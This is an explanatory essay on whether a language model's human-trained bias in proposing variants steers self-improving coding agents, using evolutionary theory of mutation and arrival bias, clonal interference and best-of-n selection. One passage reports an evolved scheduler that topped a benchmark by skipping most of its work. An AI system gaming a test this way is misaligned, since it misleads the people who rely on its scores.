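# Does a human-trained model's bias in proposing variants steer where self-improvement goes?

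## What would it mean for the source of variants to steer self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system changes its own parts, keeps the changes that help, and uses the improved system to look for more. The idea goes back to the 1960s, but most working versions are recent and rely on a large language model, a neural network that has learned to predict what text comes next from an enormous body of human writing and code. The model suggests changes, and the system keeps those that pass a test. Because the model learned from what people have already made, its suggestions tend to resemble that work. The resemblance might fade as the process runs, or it might keep influencing where the process ends up. Evolutionary biologists have long had the same kind of dispute about whether natural selection alone determines the direction of adaptation or whether the uneven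 supply of mutations also contributes.

### Proposing and selecting

A coding agent is a language model together with the software around it, called the scaffold. The scaffold consists of the instructions, the tools for opening and editing files, the memory, and the logic that controls when to call the model. It is itself code, so a coding agent can rewrite it. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) began with an agent that could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. In each round, the best agent so far looked through an archive of earlier versions and their results, chose an improvement and implemented it. The new version then worked through a set of programming tasks. The version with the best score did the next rewriting, with success counting for half the score and cost and speed for a quarter each.

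After fifteen rounds and about $7,000 in model fees, the agent's success rate on fifty problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, rose from 17% to 53%. The agent's additions included a tool that edits only the relevant lines and another that finds where a program defines a given name, both familiar from modern code editors.

The proposer in such a loop is the part that generates candidate changes, here the language model inside the current agent. Selection is testing those candidates and choosing which to keep and build on. Scores have risen considerably since 2025. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared several loops on sixty tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. All started from an agent that solved 60.0% of the tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which branches from an archive of past agents,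 reached 86.7%.

Ren and colleagues' own method reached 85.6% without scoring any candidate on a task. The language model wrote several variants of the same parent, read them, and merged the parts that seemed to fit together, while automatic checks confirmed only that the result would run. Here the model's biases affect which changes are kept as well as which are proposed. The question of whether biased proposals steer self-improvement is much clearer when something other than the proposing model does the selecting.

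### The learned prior

Before anyone tests a change, a trained model gives some changes a far higher probability than others. These unequal probabilities are its learned prior, a distribution q(*d′* | *d*) over possible next designs *d′* given the current design *d*. As Li (2026) explains in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, this distribution comes from the model's probabilities over text. The current design and its test diagnostics go into the prompt, the model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and a parser turns each string into a design.

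In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) suggested using language models to propose variants because a model trained on records of programmers' edits can approximate the edits a programmer would be likely to make. They planted up to five bugs in a short function and asked for a repair in a single step. Random edits never fixed all five in 100,000 trials, whereas the language model could. This bias toward human-like edits is therefore a large part of why these loops work at all, and any worry about it has to be weighed against that benefit.

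Strictly speaking, the prior rules almost nothing out. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, the last step of a language model's calculation normally gives every possible token, and hence every finite text, some positive probability. In practice that means little. If a result has probability *s* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ, which is tiny whenever *s* is far below 1/*n*. A change that the model proposes one time in a thousand has about a 1.5% chance of turning up in a run of fifteen proposals, and needs nearly 700 proposals for even odds. (The probability depends on *d*, of course, so a change that is remote now may become likely after a few others.)

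Li's experiments contain a small example of this steering. The task was to tune twelve settings of XGBoost, a program that makes predictions by combining many decision trees. The language-model loops all settled on trees five to seven levels deep. A conventional numerical optimiser found a good configuration at depth eight, with an unusual combination of penalties, which none of the loops proposed. Missing it made almost no difference to performance, with average scores of 0.9317 for the optimiser and 0.9314 for the best kind of loop. In a different task, the same bias could reduce performance much more.

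Designers can set a minimum probability for options the model rarely proposes. *ECCO* (2026), a system that chooses the steps a compiler uses to optimise a program, mixes the model's preferences with a uniform distribution over all available steps. If a tenth of the proposals came from the uniform distribution and there were a hundred steps, each step would have a probability of at least one in a thousand. But a design that needs three particular neglected steps in a row could still have a probability of only one in a billion.

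### The terms from biology

A mutation is a change in an organism's DNA that its descendants can inherit. Fitness is roughly the expected number of surviving offspring a variant leaves, and selection is the process by which fitter variants become more common. Biologists call mutation random in the sense that it does not arise because the organism needs it, but some mutations can still be much more frequent than others.

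Mutation bias is a systematic difference in how often different kinds of mutation occur. DNA's four letters fall into two chemical classes, with A and G in one and C and T in the other. A transition swaps a letter for the other letter in its class, while a transversion swaps it for a letter in the opposite class. Each letter has one possible transition and two transversions, so if every change were equally frequent, transversions would be twice as common as transitions. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, each transition is about four times as frequent as each transversion, which makes transitions twice as common overall. *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation* (Stoltzfus and McCandlish, 2017) starts from the same inequality of rates.

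Developmental bias arises later, between the genes and the body. It is the tendency of a developing organism to produce some forms more readily than others when its genes change. Soil centipedes have from 27 to 191 pairs of legs, but no species has an even number of pairs. Selection seems unlikely to accept 45 and 47 but never 46, so the way the embryo grows seems a more natural explanation.

In the coding agent, the benchmark score corresponds to fitness, and the learned prior corresponds to both biases combined. The prior and the two biases all act before there are variants to select from.

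### What makes a design human-like

A human-like design is close in structure, method or behaviour to designs that people have made. These are separate measurements, and a design can be close on one but not another. For example, two sorting programs may produce identical output by quite different methods, and two programs with the same structure may behave differently because a comparison in one of them is reversed.

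*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) compares programs by structure. It replaces each program's particular actions, directions and conditions with placeholders but keeps the branches and loops, so cosmetic edits don't affect the comparison. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares behaviour by running candidate formulas and heuristics on a fixed grid of inputs and measuring how far the outputs differ. Comparing methods is harder to automate, and usually a human or machine reviewer has to name the algorithm. All of this work compares machine-made candidates with one another. Measuring closeness to human designs also requires a collection of human designs, and the result will depend on who assembled it and how widely they looked.

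Being human-like doesn't guarantee readability, safety or good values. People write unreadable code and computer viruses. A program can also defeat a test with a trick familiar to people, such as skipping most of the work. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution or Illusion?* that the top-scoring program in one of their searches, a scheduler for database transactions, got its score by scheduling one transaction out of every hundred and skipping the rest.

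### Steering and delay

Suppose that the coding agent gets good results with a tool that patches lines of text and would get better ones with a tool that edits the program's grammatical structure directly, but the language model seldom proposes the structural tool. The loop might adopt text patching, eventually find the structural tool, and switch. In that case, the bias only delayed the outcome. Alternatively, by the time the model proposes the structural tool, dozens of other tools may depend on text patches. Installing the structural tool then breaks them, the score falls, and selection rejects the change, although a loop with the opposite bias would have adopted the structural tool early and kept it. In this second case, the bias steers self-improvement, because a different proposal bias would have led to a lastingly different outcome under the same selection.

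In an intermediate case, the bias only delays a change, but the delay outlasts any run. A change with probability *p* per proposal takes 1/*p* proposals to appear on average. At the roughly $470 a round that Robeyns and colleagues paid, waiting for a one-in-a-million change would cost about $470 million. Anyone who looks only at finished runs will mistake this delay for steering. The distinction affects the remedy, because cheaper or more numerous proposals shorten a delay but don't help a change that selection rejects whenever it arrives.

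Engineers know a great deal about how human-built software works and fails, and they use that knowledge to judge new systems. If the learned prior steers self-improvement, that knowledge remains a fair guide to what the loops produce. If the prior only delays a move away from human-like designs, the knowledge will become unreliable at some point, and engineers would want to know when.

### A test that separates them

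Telling steering from delay requires changing the proposer, holding selection fixed, and running long enough for any temporary difference to close. Biologists can change the proposer directly. The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes how Deepa Agashe and colleagues altered the DNA-copying machinery of *E. coli* to give strains different mutation spectra (the relative rates of different kinds of mutation). Strains biased towards kinds that are rare in the ordinary bacterium had access to a wider range of beneficial mutations. Exaggerating the natural bias reduced the supply of beneficial mutations by as much as a factor of ten. This shows that the spectrum changes which mutations are available to selection, but it doesn't show that populations end up in different places.

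*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) is the nearest equivalent for coding agents. The researchers used one language model, six tasks and a fixed scorer for each task, and varied only a short statement of values in the agent's instructions. The "openness" statement favoured bold changes, while the "conservation" statement favoured cautious ones. Each condition had ten runs of fifteen rounds. The programs started out similar and became more different over the rounds. On a polygon-drawing problem from a programming contest, every conservation run kept a column-based search, while every openness run ended with one of two other methods and outscored every conservation run.

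This looks like steering, but delay could also explain it. The conservation runs had lower scores and still had room to improve, and fifteen rounds are too few to tell whether they would have caught up by the same route. A lasting difference between runs with equally good scores would be stronger evidence. Selection was also not entirely fixed, because the agent decided which changes to commit while it could see the value statement. The effect also depends on how much freedom the task gives the agent. In the puzzle game 2048, the gap between runs with different value statements shrank by more than half when Liang and colleagues fixed the game-playing engine and let the agent adjust only the engine's settings.

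Swapping the whole model is a bigger change of proposer, though perhaps not as big as it seems. Zhang and colleagues ran fifteen language models from the same starting populations under the same selection rule, and models with nearly equal ability on single attempts finished far apart after thirty generations. But when Li replaced Anthropic's Claude with OpenAI's Codex on the XGBoost task, the average scores were 0.9314 and 0.9306, too close to tell apart with three runs each. Li concludes that the task sets the ceiling. The two models may instead share a bias because their human training material largely overlaps, in which case exchanging them barely tests that bias. A proposer with no human training is a better contrast, and in Li's experiment the numerical optimiser was the one that went somewhere different.

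The number of candidates the loop tests before it adopts one also has to stay the same. Its biological counterpart is the mutation supply, the number of new mutations entering a population per generation. Mutation bias has less influence as that supply grows, according to the review *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*.

Oved and colleagues show how easily a short comparison misleads. They kept the language model constant and compared three search strategies, running each forty times for two hundred rounds. On a data-transfer task, the strategy with the lowest expected score for a single run had the highest score when the best of forty runs was counted. One run per proposer, stopped at a customary length, is therefore weak evidence. A gap between proposers that stops shrinking as the runs get longer, measured over many runs, would be more convincing.

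### Frozen and retrained proposers

So far the language model itself has stayed the same. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, divide what an agent can change about itself into its assets (such as memory and tools), its architecture, and its model parameters, the numerical weights that store what a language model has learned. A frozen proposer keeps the same weights during the loop, however much the scaffold around it changes, while a retrained proposer has its weights updated on what the loop selected.

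The distribution of proposals, q(*d′* | *d*), changes whenever *d* changes, even if the weights are frozen. Instructions can also shift it, but the shift may not last. When Liang and colleagues let agents rewrite their own value statements on the polygon problem, the differences between conditions shrank about threefold, with openness falling and conservation rising. We would expect this if the model were returning to its underlying habits, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

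Retraining can change which variants the model tends to propose. Lehman and colleagues suggested fine-tuning the model on its successful edits, so that it routinely suggests changes it once found by luck. If selection has favoured unfamiliar designs, this could move the prior away from its human starting point. Retraining could also narrow the prior. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) treats the simple case of a model refitted repeatedly to its own output, without selection. A form with frequency *p* is missing from a batch of *M* independent draws with probability (1 − *p*)ᴹ, so a one-in-a-thousand form has a 37% chance of being missing from a batch of a thousand. The rarest forms are the most likely to disappear, and a model that gives unseen forms zero probability cannot produce them again.

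## How can a bias in variation direct adaptation without overpowering selection?

For much of the twentieth century, most evolutionary biologists thought Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane had shown by calculation that mutation bias could not direct evolution. Fisher and Haldane were two founders of population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene variants become more or less common.

### Mutation as a weak pressure

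In a population where everyone starts with the same variant of a gene, that variant may mutate into a second one far more often than the second mutates back. If nothing else happened, the second variant would slowly take over. But if its carriers leave fewer offspring, selection removes copies of it while mutation adds them at a rate *u* per generation. The two processes balance when the variant's frequency is about *u*/*s*, where the selection coefficient *s* is the fractional reduction in offspring. With a mutation rate of one in 100,000 and 1% fewer offspring (*s* = 0.01), about one individual in a thousand carries the second variant.

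Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, describes why Fisher and Haldane believed selection would always overpower mutation. They thought selection coefficients of 0.01 or 0.001 were common, and all known mutation rates were far lower. Fisher concluded in 1930, without needing fossil evidence or experiments, that biologists should discard every theory that gave mutation "a power of directing the course of evolution". The historian William Provine later called the argument one of population genetics' vital contributions to the Modern Synthesis, the mid-century union of Darwin's theory with genetics, because it seemed to eliminate the main rival theories.

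Fisher's calculation is correct, but it applies more narrowly than he thought. It concerns a harmful variant, and it treats mutation only as something that changes the frequencies of variants, which selection does far more quickly. That comparison is decisive only if the relevant variants are already in the population. In a population of 1,000, selection can easily add the six carriers needed to raise a variant from 50% to 50.6%. Raising a variant from zero to 0.6% also takes six carriers, but selection can't produce the first one, because it can only multiply variants that already exist.

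The founders of the Modern Synthesis made this assumption knowingly and had evidence for it. In fewer than twenty generations, William Castle had bred mottled "hooded" rats until their coats were almost entirely black or almost entirely white. This was too fast for new mutations to have contributed much, so selection must have acted on variants the rats already carried, which sexual reproduction shuffled into new combinations. If wild populations carry similar variation for every trait they might need, adaptation never has to depend on new mutations. The botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins therefore wrote in 1966 that even doubling or tripling the mutation rate would make very little difference. Theorists often left mutation out altogether. A. W. F. Edwards's 1977 book on the mathematics of the field, for example, has hundreds of equations but no term for mutation.

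### Two improvements, neither of them present

Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, asked what happens when the stock is missing. Their model population starts with identical individuals. Two mutations are possible, and both are improvements, but one arises more often and the other is more beneficial. (If the same mutation had both advantages, the outcome would be obvious.)

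*Climbing Mount Probable* (Stoltzfus and Yampolsky, 2009) presents a version in which the frequent variant arises at a rate of one in 100,000 per generation and gives its carriers a 1% advantage. The better variant gives a 2% advantage and arises up to a thousand times less often. A computer simulates mutation and reproduction until one variant has taken over the population. It repeats this hundreds of times for each combination of settings and counts how often each variant takes over.

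The simulated population spends most of its time waiting. In a population of 1,000, the frequent variant appears about once in a hundred generations, and it usually disappears because its first few carriers happen to leave no offspring. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new variant with a small advantage *s* survives this early risk with a probability of about 2*s*, which is 2% here. The population therefore waits around 5,000 generations on average for a copy of the frequent variant that will spread.

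At this population size, the ratio of wins for the frequent variant to wins for the better one was roughly half the mutation bias. A variant that arose a hundred times as often won about fifty times as often, even though selection favoured the other two to one. In a population of ten, chance outweighed the difference in advantage, and the ratio of wins equalled the mutation bias. In populations of up to a million, the effect was less than proportional because beneficial variants overlap and compete (clonal interference), but a stronger mutation bias still produced more wins for the frequent variant.

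Two further sets of runs are evidence against the idea that mutation and selection are opposing forces. Stoltzfus varied the strength of selection 200-fold while keeping the better variant's advantage at twice the other's, and the ratio of wins stayed the same. If selection opposed mutation, stronger selection should have reduced mutation's effect. Stoltzfus also lowered both mutation rates together. This should have weakened mutation's effect if the two were opposing forces, but the outcomes moved closer to the simple ratio.

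The effect disappeared when both variants were in the population from the start. Stoltzfus and Yampolsky began with fifty carriers of each in a population of 10,000, or 0.5%, and mutation bias then made essentially no difference anywhere in its thousandfold range. With fifty carriers, the better variant has about an 87% chance of escaping early loss by chance. After that, its ratio to the other variant grows by about 1% every generation, which compounds to a factor of roughly 19,000 over a thousand generations. A twofold difference in advantage, which gives only a twofold preference between variants that arrive separately, therefore nearly decides the outcome when they compete side by side.

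Stoltzfus compares the two situations to a buffet and a sushi conveyor. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry takes cherry. If a conveyor brings five plates of salmon for every plate of tuna, a customer who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon, because the plates arrive one at a time. Fisher and Haldane had in effect analysed the buffet, where all the options are available at once.

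### The odds of arriving and spreading

The result at small population sizes follows from a short calculation. Suppose a population has *N* copies of a gene, which can mutate to beneficial variant A at rate *u*ᴀ or to beneficial variant B at rate *u*ʙ. New copies of A appear at a rate of *Nu*ᴀ per generation. Each spreads through the whole population with a probability of about 2*s*ᴀ, so copies of A that will succeed appear at a rate of 2*Nu*ᴀ*s*ᴀ. The same reasoning gives 2*Nu*ʙ*s*ʙ for B. In the origin-fixation regime, where each beneficial variant spreads or dies out before the next appears, whichever successful copy comes first takes over. The odds are therefore the ratio of the two rates:

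P(A first) / P(B first) = (2*Nu*ᴀ*s*ᴀ) / (2*Nu*ʙ*s*ʙ) = (*u*ᴀ / *u*ʙ) × (*s*ᴀ / *s*ʙ)

Suppose that A arises nine times as often as B, but B is three times as beneficial. The odds that the population adopts A first are 9 × 1/3, or 3 to 1. For example, in 10,000 generations A might arise nine times, with a 2% chance of spreading each time, while B arises once, with a 6% chance. On average, A then spreads 0.18 times and B 0.06 times, so the population adopts A first in three cases out of four.

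Fisher's argument relied on mutation rates being tiny compared with selection coefficients, which they are. This formula instead divides one mutation rate by another and one selection coefficient by another. If both mutation rates fell by a factor of a million, the population would wait a million times longer, but the odds would still be 3 to 1. Doubling a variant's mutation rate improves its odds exactly as much as doubling its benefit. Stoltzfus and Yampolsky describe this mechanism, called arrival bias, as "first come, first served".

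In *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014) derive a slightly more general version of the formula. It uses the exact probabilities of spreading instead of 2*s*, which is accurate only for small advantages. They also warn that the formula describes a narrow regime. Biologists routinely apply such models to fruit flies, yeast and *E. coli*, whose populations are so large that new variants probably arise while earlier ones are still spreading. Even within the regime, the formula gives the odds only for the next variant to take over. A population that adopts A first might still adopt B afterwards.

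### A bias in reaching and a bias in gripping

Stoltzfus and Yampolsky explain the idea with a blind robot climbing a mountain. The robot touches a possible hold, then either commits its weight to it or lets go. It is more likely to commit to higher holds, so over time it climbs. If the robot has longer limbs on its left side, it touches more holds on the left, so it still climbs but drifts left. On a rugged mountain it will probably get stuck on a peak to the left of where it started, while on a smooth cone it will spiral up to the only summit.

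The robot's longer limbs affect which holds it touches, and its preference for height affects which of those it keeps, so the limbs never pull it downhill. If several holds would take it upwards, the bias in reaching influences which one it uses. Similarly, every variant that takes over in the Yampolsky–Stoltzfus model is an improvement on what came before, including those that win because they arise often. A bias in variation can therefore direct adaptation while selection stays strong, provided there is more than one way to improve.

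The bias in variation and selection can still favour different variants, as in the 9-to-3 example, where selection favours B. But both variants there are improvements, and the bias affects which one comes first. Fisher and Haldane asked whether mutation could force a harmful variant on a population, and their answer still stands.

### From genes to forms

The rate *u* in the formula can also be the total rate of all the mutations that produce a particular form of the organism, so the bias need not come from the chemistry of DNA. If four mutations lead to one form and only one leads to another, the first form arises four times as often even when every mutation is equally likely. Developmental bias enters the calculation through this mapping from genes to forms.

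The genetic code is the simplest such mapping. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, called codons, and most codons specify one of the twenty amino acids that make up proteins. The amino acid methionine has only one codon, ATG. Changing one letter of ATG can produce nine other codons. One of them (GTG) specifies valine, two (CTG and TTG) specify leucine, and three (ATA, ATC and ATT) specify isoleucine. The other three each specify a different amino acid. If all single-letter changes are equally frequent, a methionine in a protein will become isoleucine three times as often as it becomes valine. If both replacements improve the protein equally, isoleucine is three times as likely as valine to be adopted first. Valine would have to be three times as beneficial for the two to be equally likely.

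A mutation bias would combine with this one. The changes from ATG to GTG and ATA are transitions, while the other four changes just mentioned are transversions. If each transition is four times as frequent as each transversion, as in *E. coli*, then valine, leucine and isoleucine arise in the proportions 4 : 2 : 6 before any selection. Isoleucine then arises 1.5 times as often as valine instead of three times as often, and leucine drops from second place to third.

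The biologist Jack King made a similar argument in 1971. Serine has six codons and methionine has one, so if a change to either would improve a protein, serine is roughly six times as likely to take over. King added that once serine is in place, a change to methionine may no longer help.

Biologists used to call such tendencies "constraints", which suggests that some forms are possible and others are not. In the formula, a form that arises half as often as another has half the odds, other things being equal. An impossible form is the extreme case where *u* is zero, as it may be for soil centipedes with an even number of leg pairs.

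### The developmentalists' missing mechanism

Some biologists who studied embryos had been making a broader claim of this kind for years. In 1980 Pere Alberch compared evolution to a game in which selection may decide the winner, but development non-randomly influences who plays. According to an essay in Rasskin-Gutman and de Renzi's collection *Pere Alberch* (2009), Alberch saw the origin of a change and its spread as separate problems, and thought evolutionary biology had neglected the first.

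*The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas*, by Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, describes how Alberch and Gale treated the developing limbs of frog and salamander embryos to stop cells from dividing. With fewer cells, the limbs grew fewer digits. Frogs tended to lose the first digit, while salamanders tended to lose the fourth and fifth. Frog and salamander species that lost digits during evolution have largely lost the same ones as the treated embryos of their group. In both groups, the digits that form last are lost first.

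The match is striking, but it doesn't explain how a tendency in embryos could prevail in a population under selection. Ernst Mayr, a leading figure of the Modern Synthesis, thought it couldn't. He separated proximate causes, such as how a limb grows, from ultimate causes, such as why selection favoured that limb. *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes* quotes his remark that knowing how genes build a body "tells us absolutely nothing about the steps" by which selection assembled those genes. For Mayr, selection was "the only direction-giving factor in evolution".

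In 1985 John Maynard Smith, Alberch and seven colleagues published what became the standard paper on developmental constraints. They acknowledged Fisher and Haldane's argument and said it deserved another look, but they did not refute it. Reeve and Sherman fairly objected in 1993 that the paper contained "no delineation of a mechanism". The paper showed that development makes some variants more likely than others, which few people doubted, but it did not explain why selection would not suppress the consequences.

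The Yampolsky–Stoltzfus model provides the mechanism that Reeve and Sherman had asked for. Selection doesn't suppress the bias because, when variants arrive one at a time, the frequent variant doesn't have to compete with a better one that has yet to appear. The model also gives the size of the effect, which earlier arguments about constraints did not.

This only partly answers Mayr. Knowing how a frog's foot develops doesn't explain why fewer digits were useful to the frog. But if several changes would have been useful, knowing which one development produces most often helps predict which one the population adopted, so selection isn't always the only source of direction. It might be nearly the only one in populations that already have many variants, such as Castle's rats. The model can't show how common such populations are, and critics such as Svensson and Berger doubt that the conditions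 for a strong arrival bias are often met.

Other population geneticists have replied that this idea is not new. Stoltzfus reports that one eminent theorist considered the discussion unnecessary among professionals because they all believe in mutation, selection and drift (random changes in frequency). The component ideas are certainly old. A 1936 textbook stated that a gene produced twice by mutation has twice the chance of surviving. Yet McCandlish and Stoltzfus found no model that explicitly multiplied the rate of arrival by the probability of spreading until 1969, more than forty years after Haldane calculated that probability. Biologists then used such models mostly for mutations with little or no effect on fitness, where a role for mutation bias was uncontroversial.

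The larger gap is in the evidence for visible traits. Laboratory studies of microbes have linked mutation bias to adaptation at the level of single DNA letters, but Stoltzfus concedes in *A new evolutionary cause, and some implications* that nobody has yet made a rigorous case for developmental bias in the evolution of visible traits. Amphibian digits and beetle horns are suggestive examples. To apply the formula to Alberch's frogs, biologists would need to know how often mutations remove each digit, how much each loss benefits the animal, and whether those variants were already present when selection began to favour smaller feet.

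## When does selection cancel the bias?

Most populations fall between two extremes, one where all the beneficial variants are present at once and one where each spreads fully before the next appears. Variants arrive one at a time, but new ones appear while earlier ones are still spreading. The more they overlap, the less their order of arrival matters. Likewise, the order in which an AI system proposes candidates matters less when it tests several before adopting one.

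### How a late arrival can win

Bacteria mostly reproduce by copying themselves, so two beneficial mutations that arise in different cells usually can't combine in one descendant. Instead, the descendants of the two cells compete, which is called clonal interference. This competition lets selection favor one variant over another even if they arose at different times.

Suppose a variant with a 1% advantage appears in a population of a million and escapes early loss. It would take roughly 1,400 generations to spread to half the population. A variant with a 2% advantage appears 500 generations after the first. It grows twice as fast, so it catches up about 500 generations later, when each variant has only about 20,000 carriers, or 2% of the population. From then on the better variant pulls ahead, so the first variant's head start makes no difference to the outcome.

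A head start is decisive only if the early variant takes over before a better one arrives. If the better variant arises at a rate of one in a million, a population of a million produces a copy that will avoid early loss every 25 generations on average. A population of 1,000 produces one every 25,000 generations. The early variant needs only about 1,400 generations to take over the smaller population completely, so it has usually done so long before such a copy of the better variant appears.

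Schenk, Zwart and colleagues, in *Population size mediates the contribution of high-rate and large-benefit mutations*, calculated how much more beneficial a rare mutation must be to be as likely to spread as a common one. When beneficial mutations spread one at a time, a mutation that arises a hundred times less often than its rival must be a hundred times as beneficial. In a population of 200 million, it only needs to be twice as beneficial.

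They also tested the effect of population size by exposing 72 populations of about two million *E. coli* and 24 of about 200 million to rising doses of the antibiotic cefotaxime for about 500 generations. Deletions and duplications of long stretches of DNA spread more often in the smaller populations, while changes to single letters spread more often in the larger ones. By fitting simulations to these results, they estimated that beneficial deletions and duplications arose about 300 times as often as beneficial single-letter changes. However, the deletions and duplications increased fitness by only 14% on average, compared with 41% for the single-letter changes. The larger populations ended up tolerating roughly fifty times as much antibiotic as the smaller ones.

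The researchers raised the dose faster for populations that adapted faster, so the larger populations generally faced more of the drug, which weakens the comparison. But among populations of the same size, the dose didn't predict which kind of mutation they adopted. A deletion common in the smaller populations removed the gene for an enzyme that the larger populations often improved instead. A lineage that has lost every copy of that gene can no longer improve it, so the frequent mutation may have prevented a better adaptation.

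### Measuring the influence of mutation

Mutation influence, written β, is a single number for how strongly adaptive changes follow mutation rates. Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions*, define it for changes from a codon *c* to an amino acid *a*:

expected number of adaptive changes ∝ *f*(*c*) × *μ*(*c*, *a*)^β

Here *f*(*c*) is the codon's share of all codons in the organism's genes, and *μ*(*c*, *a*) is the total rate of the mutations that turn it into a codon for *a*. Suppose two changes start from equally common codons, and one arises nine times as often as the other. If β is 1, the population adopts the more frequent change nine times as often. If β is 0.5, the ratio falls to three (the square root of nine), and if β is 0, the difference in rates has no effect. Taking logarithms of both sides makes β the slope of a straight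 line, so researchers can estimate it by comparing counts of adaptive changes with mutation rates measured separately.

To find out what affects β, Cano and colleagues simulated a gene of 500 codons. They made a chosen fraction of the possible amino-acid changes beneficial, with an average benefit of 3%, and the rest harmful. Mutations arose in the proportions typical of baker's yeast. Each run ended when one sequence had taken over the population, and they recorded that sequence's beneficial mutations. They generated fifty datasets of a thousand runs each for every combination of population size, mutation rate and fraction of beneficial changes.

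At the lowest mutation supply, β was about 1, as the origin-fixation formula predicts. As the supply increased, β fell towards 0 and the estimates became more scattered. In real species, β need not be near 0. In *Molecular adaptation reflects taxon-specific mutational biases*, Gitschlag, Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2025) estimated a closely related measure at about 0.7 to 0.8 across fourteen species.

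In the simulations, mutation rates predicted the outcome better when more mutations were beneficial, except at high mutation supply, where the predictions were always poor. The improvement is surprising because more beneficial variants would compete at once, which could be expected to make mutation rates a worse guide.

Cano and colleagues explain this by the breadth of the classes in a mutation spectrum. The spectrum consists of six rates, one for each kind of single-letter change, and altering any one of them affects about 60 of the 354 possible codon-to-amino-acid changes. If only a few changes are beneficial, the outcome depends mostly on which ones they are. If many are beneficial and they are spread across all the classes, the differences between the classes show up in the results. A bias can therefore influence outcomes in full proportion to its size and still be of little use for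 predicting any particular one. For an AI system, knowing that a model favours small edits might help to predict the overall mix of a thousand adopted changes, but not which single change solves a hard problem.

These runs stopped as soon as one sequence had taken over, so they show which improvement a population adopts first, but not whether the bias steers the population or only delays it.

A larger population does not always weaken the bias's effect. *Mutation-biased adaptation is consequential even in large bacterial populations* (2025) describes simulations and experiments with two *E. coli* strains that have high mutation rates and different mutation biases. The strains tended to evolve resistance to an antibiotic by different genetic routes. The bias's effect could become stronger as the population grew, depending on how well the bias matched what selection favoured. This could happen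 if the mutations made more common by the bias include the most beneficial ones, because a large population finds those reliably and selection then picks them. The two biases also left the bacteria vulnerable to different sets of other antibiotics, even in large populations.

### Keeping the best of *n* candidates

An AI loop that tests *n* candidates and keeps the best one creates a similar competition. Suppose that a model proposes two kinds of useful change, and the better kind makes up 10% of its useful proposals. If the test ranks the candidates correctly, the loop adopts the better change whenever it appears among *n* useful candidates. If the proposals are independent, this happens with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

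For *n* = 1, the probability is 10%, so the outcome simply follows the model's preferences. It rises to 65% for *n* = 10 and 99.5% for *n* = 50, at which point selection has almost completely cancelled the bias. A stronger bias is much harder to cancel:

| Better change's share of useful proposals | *n* = 1 | *n* = 10 | *n* = 50 | *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
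| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| One in a billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1 million |

Selection can't favour a change that is never proposed, however much better it would be. If the better change makes up one in a billion useful candidates, even a million useful candidates have only a 0.1% chance of including it.

The same loop can therefore cancel one of a model's biases and leave another at full strength. With fifty candidates, doubling a variant's share of proposals from 10% to 20% raises the probability that it appears at least once from 99.5% to 99.999%, which hardly matters. Doubling a one-in-a-billion share doubles that probability. β, the influence of the model's preferences, is close to 0 in the first case and close to 1 in the second. It shifts between the two at a share of around 1/*n*.

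The calculation counts only useful candidates. If one proposal in twenty is useful, getting fifty useful candidates takes about a thousand proposals. The calculation also assumes that the test can identify the better change. If the test is too noisy to distinguish the changes, every useful candidate is equally likely to rank first, and the better change wins only 10% of the time however large *n* is. To cancel the bias, a loop needs an accurate test as well as many candidates.

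### When improvements don't run out

Cano and colleagues' simulated gene allows only a limited number of changes. In 2020, Gomez, Bertram and Masel published a model without that limit, in which two traits can both improve forever. Beneficial mutations are more frequent in one trait and larger in the other. The population is asexual, so improvements in different lineages compete.

The important quantity is how fast each trait would raise fitness if it were evolving alone. In the origin-fixation regime, with *N* individuals, beneficial mutations at rate *U* and an advantage of *s* each, successful mutations appear at a rate of 2*NUs*. Each one adds *s* to fitness, so the speed is

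*v* = 2*NUs* × *s* = 2*NUs*²

Here a mutation's benefit affects both how often it spreads and how much it adds to fitness when it does. In the earlier example, A arose nine times as often as B and was a third as beneficial. If each were the next step in an endless series of similar mutations, A's series would advance three times as often as B's in steps a third as large, so both would raise fitness at the same speed.

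When both traits evolve together, the trait that would evolve faster on its own accounts for most of the adaptation. The other trait stalls because lineages that improve it keep losing to lineages gaining fitness faster. A large enough mutation bias can therefore determine which trait improves, even if the other trait offers larger benefits.

When many mutations compete, the mutation bias needed to outweigh a difference in benefit is usually much larger. Gomez, Bertram and Masel found that the difference in mutation rate had to be at least ten to twelve times the difference in benefit, and they found real cases where it was. But if beneficial mutations are so frequent that their rate, *U*, exceeds their benefit, *s*, the speed of adaptation is again only about twice as sensitive to benefit as to mutation rate, even though mutations compete constantly.

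The two models give different results because repeats of a frequent mutation have different effects in each. In the model with a finite set of mutations, another copy of one the population already has adds very little. Once all the beneficial mutations are present, a higher rate gives the frequent ones no further advantage, and selection picks the best. In the open-ended model, each improvement can be followed by another of the same kind. A lineage can gain a second and third frequent improvement before another lineage gains its first rare one, so the higher rate remains an advantage.

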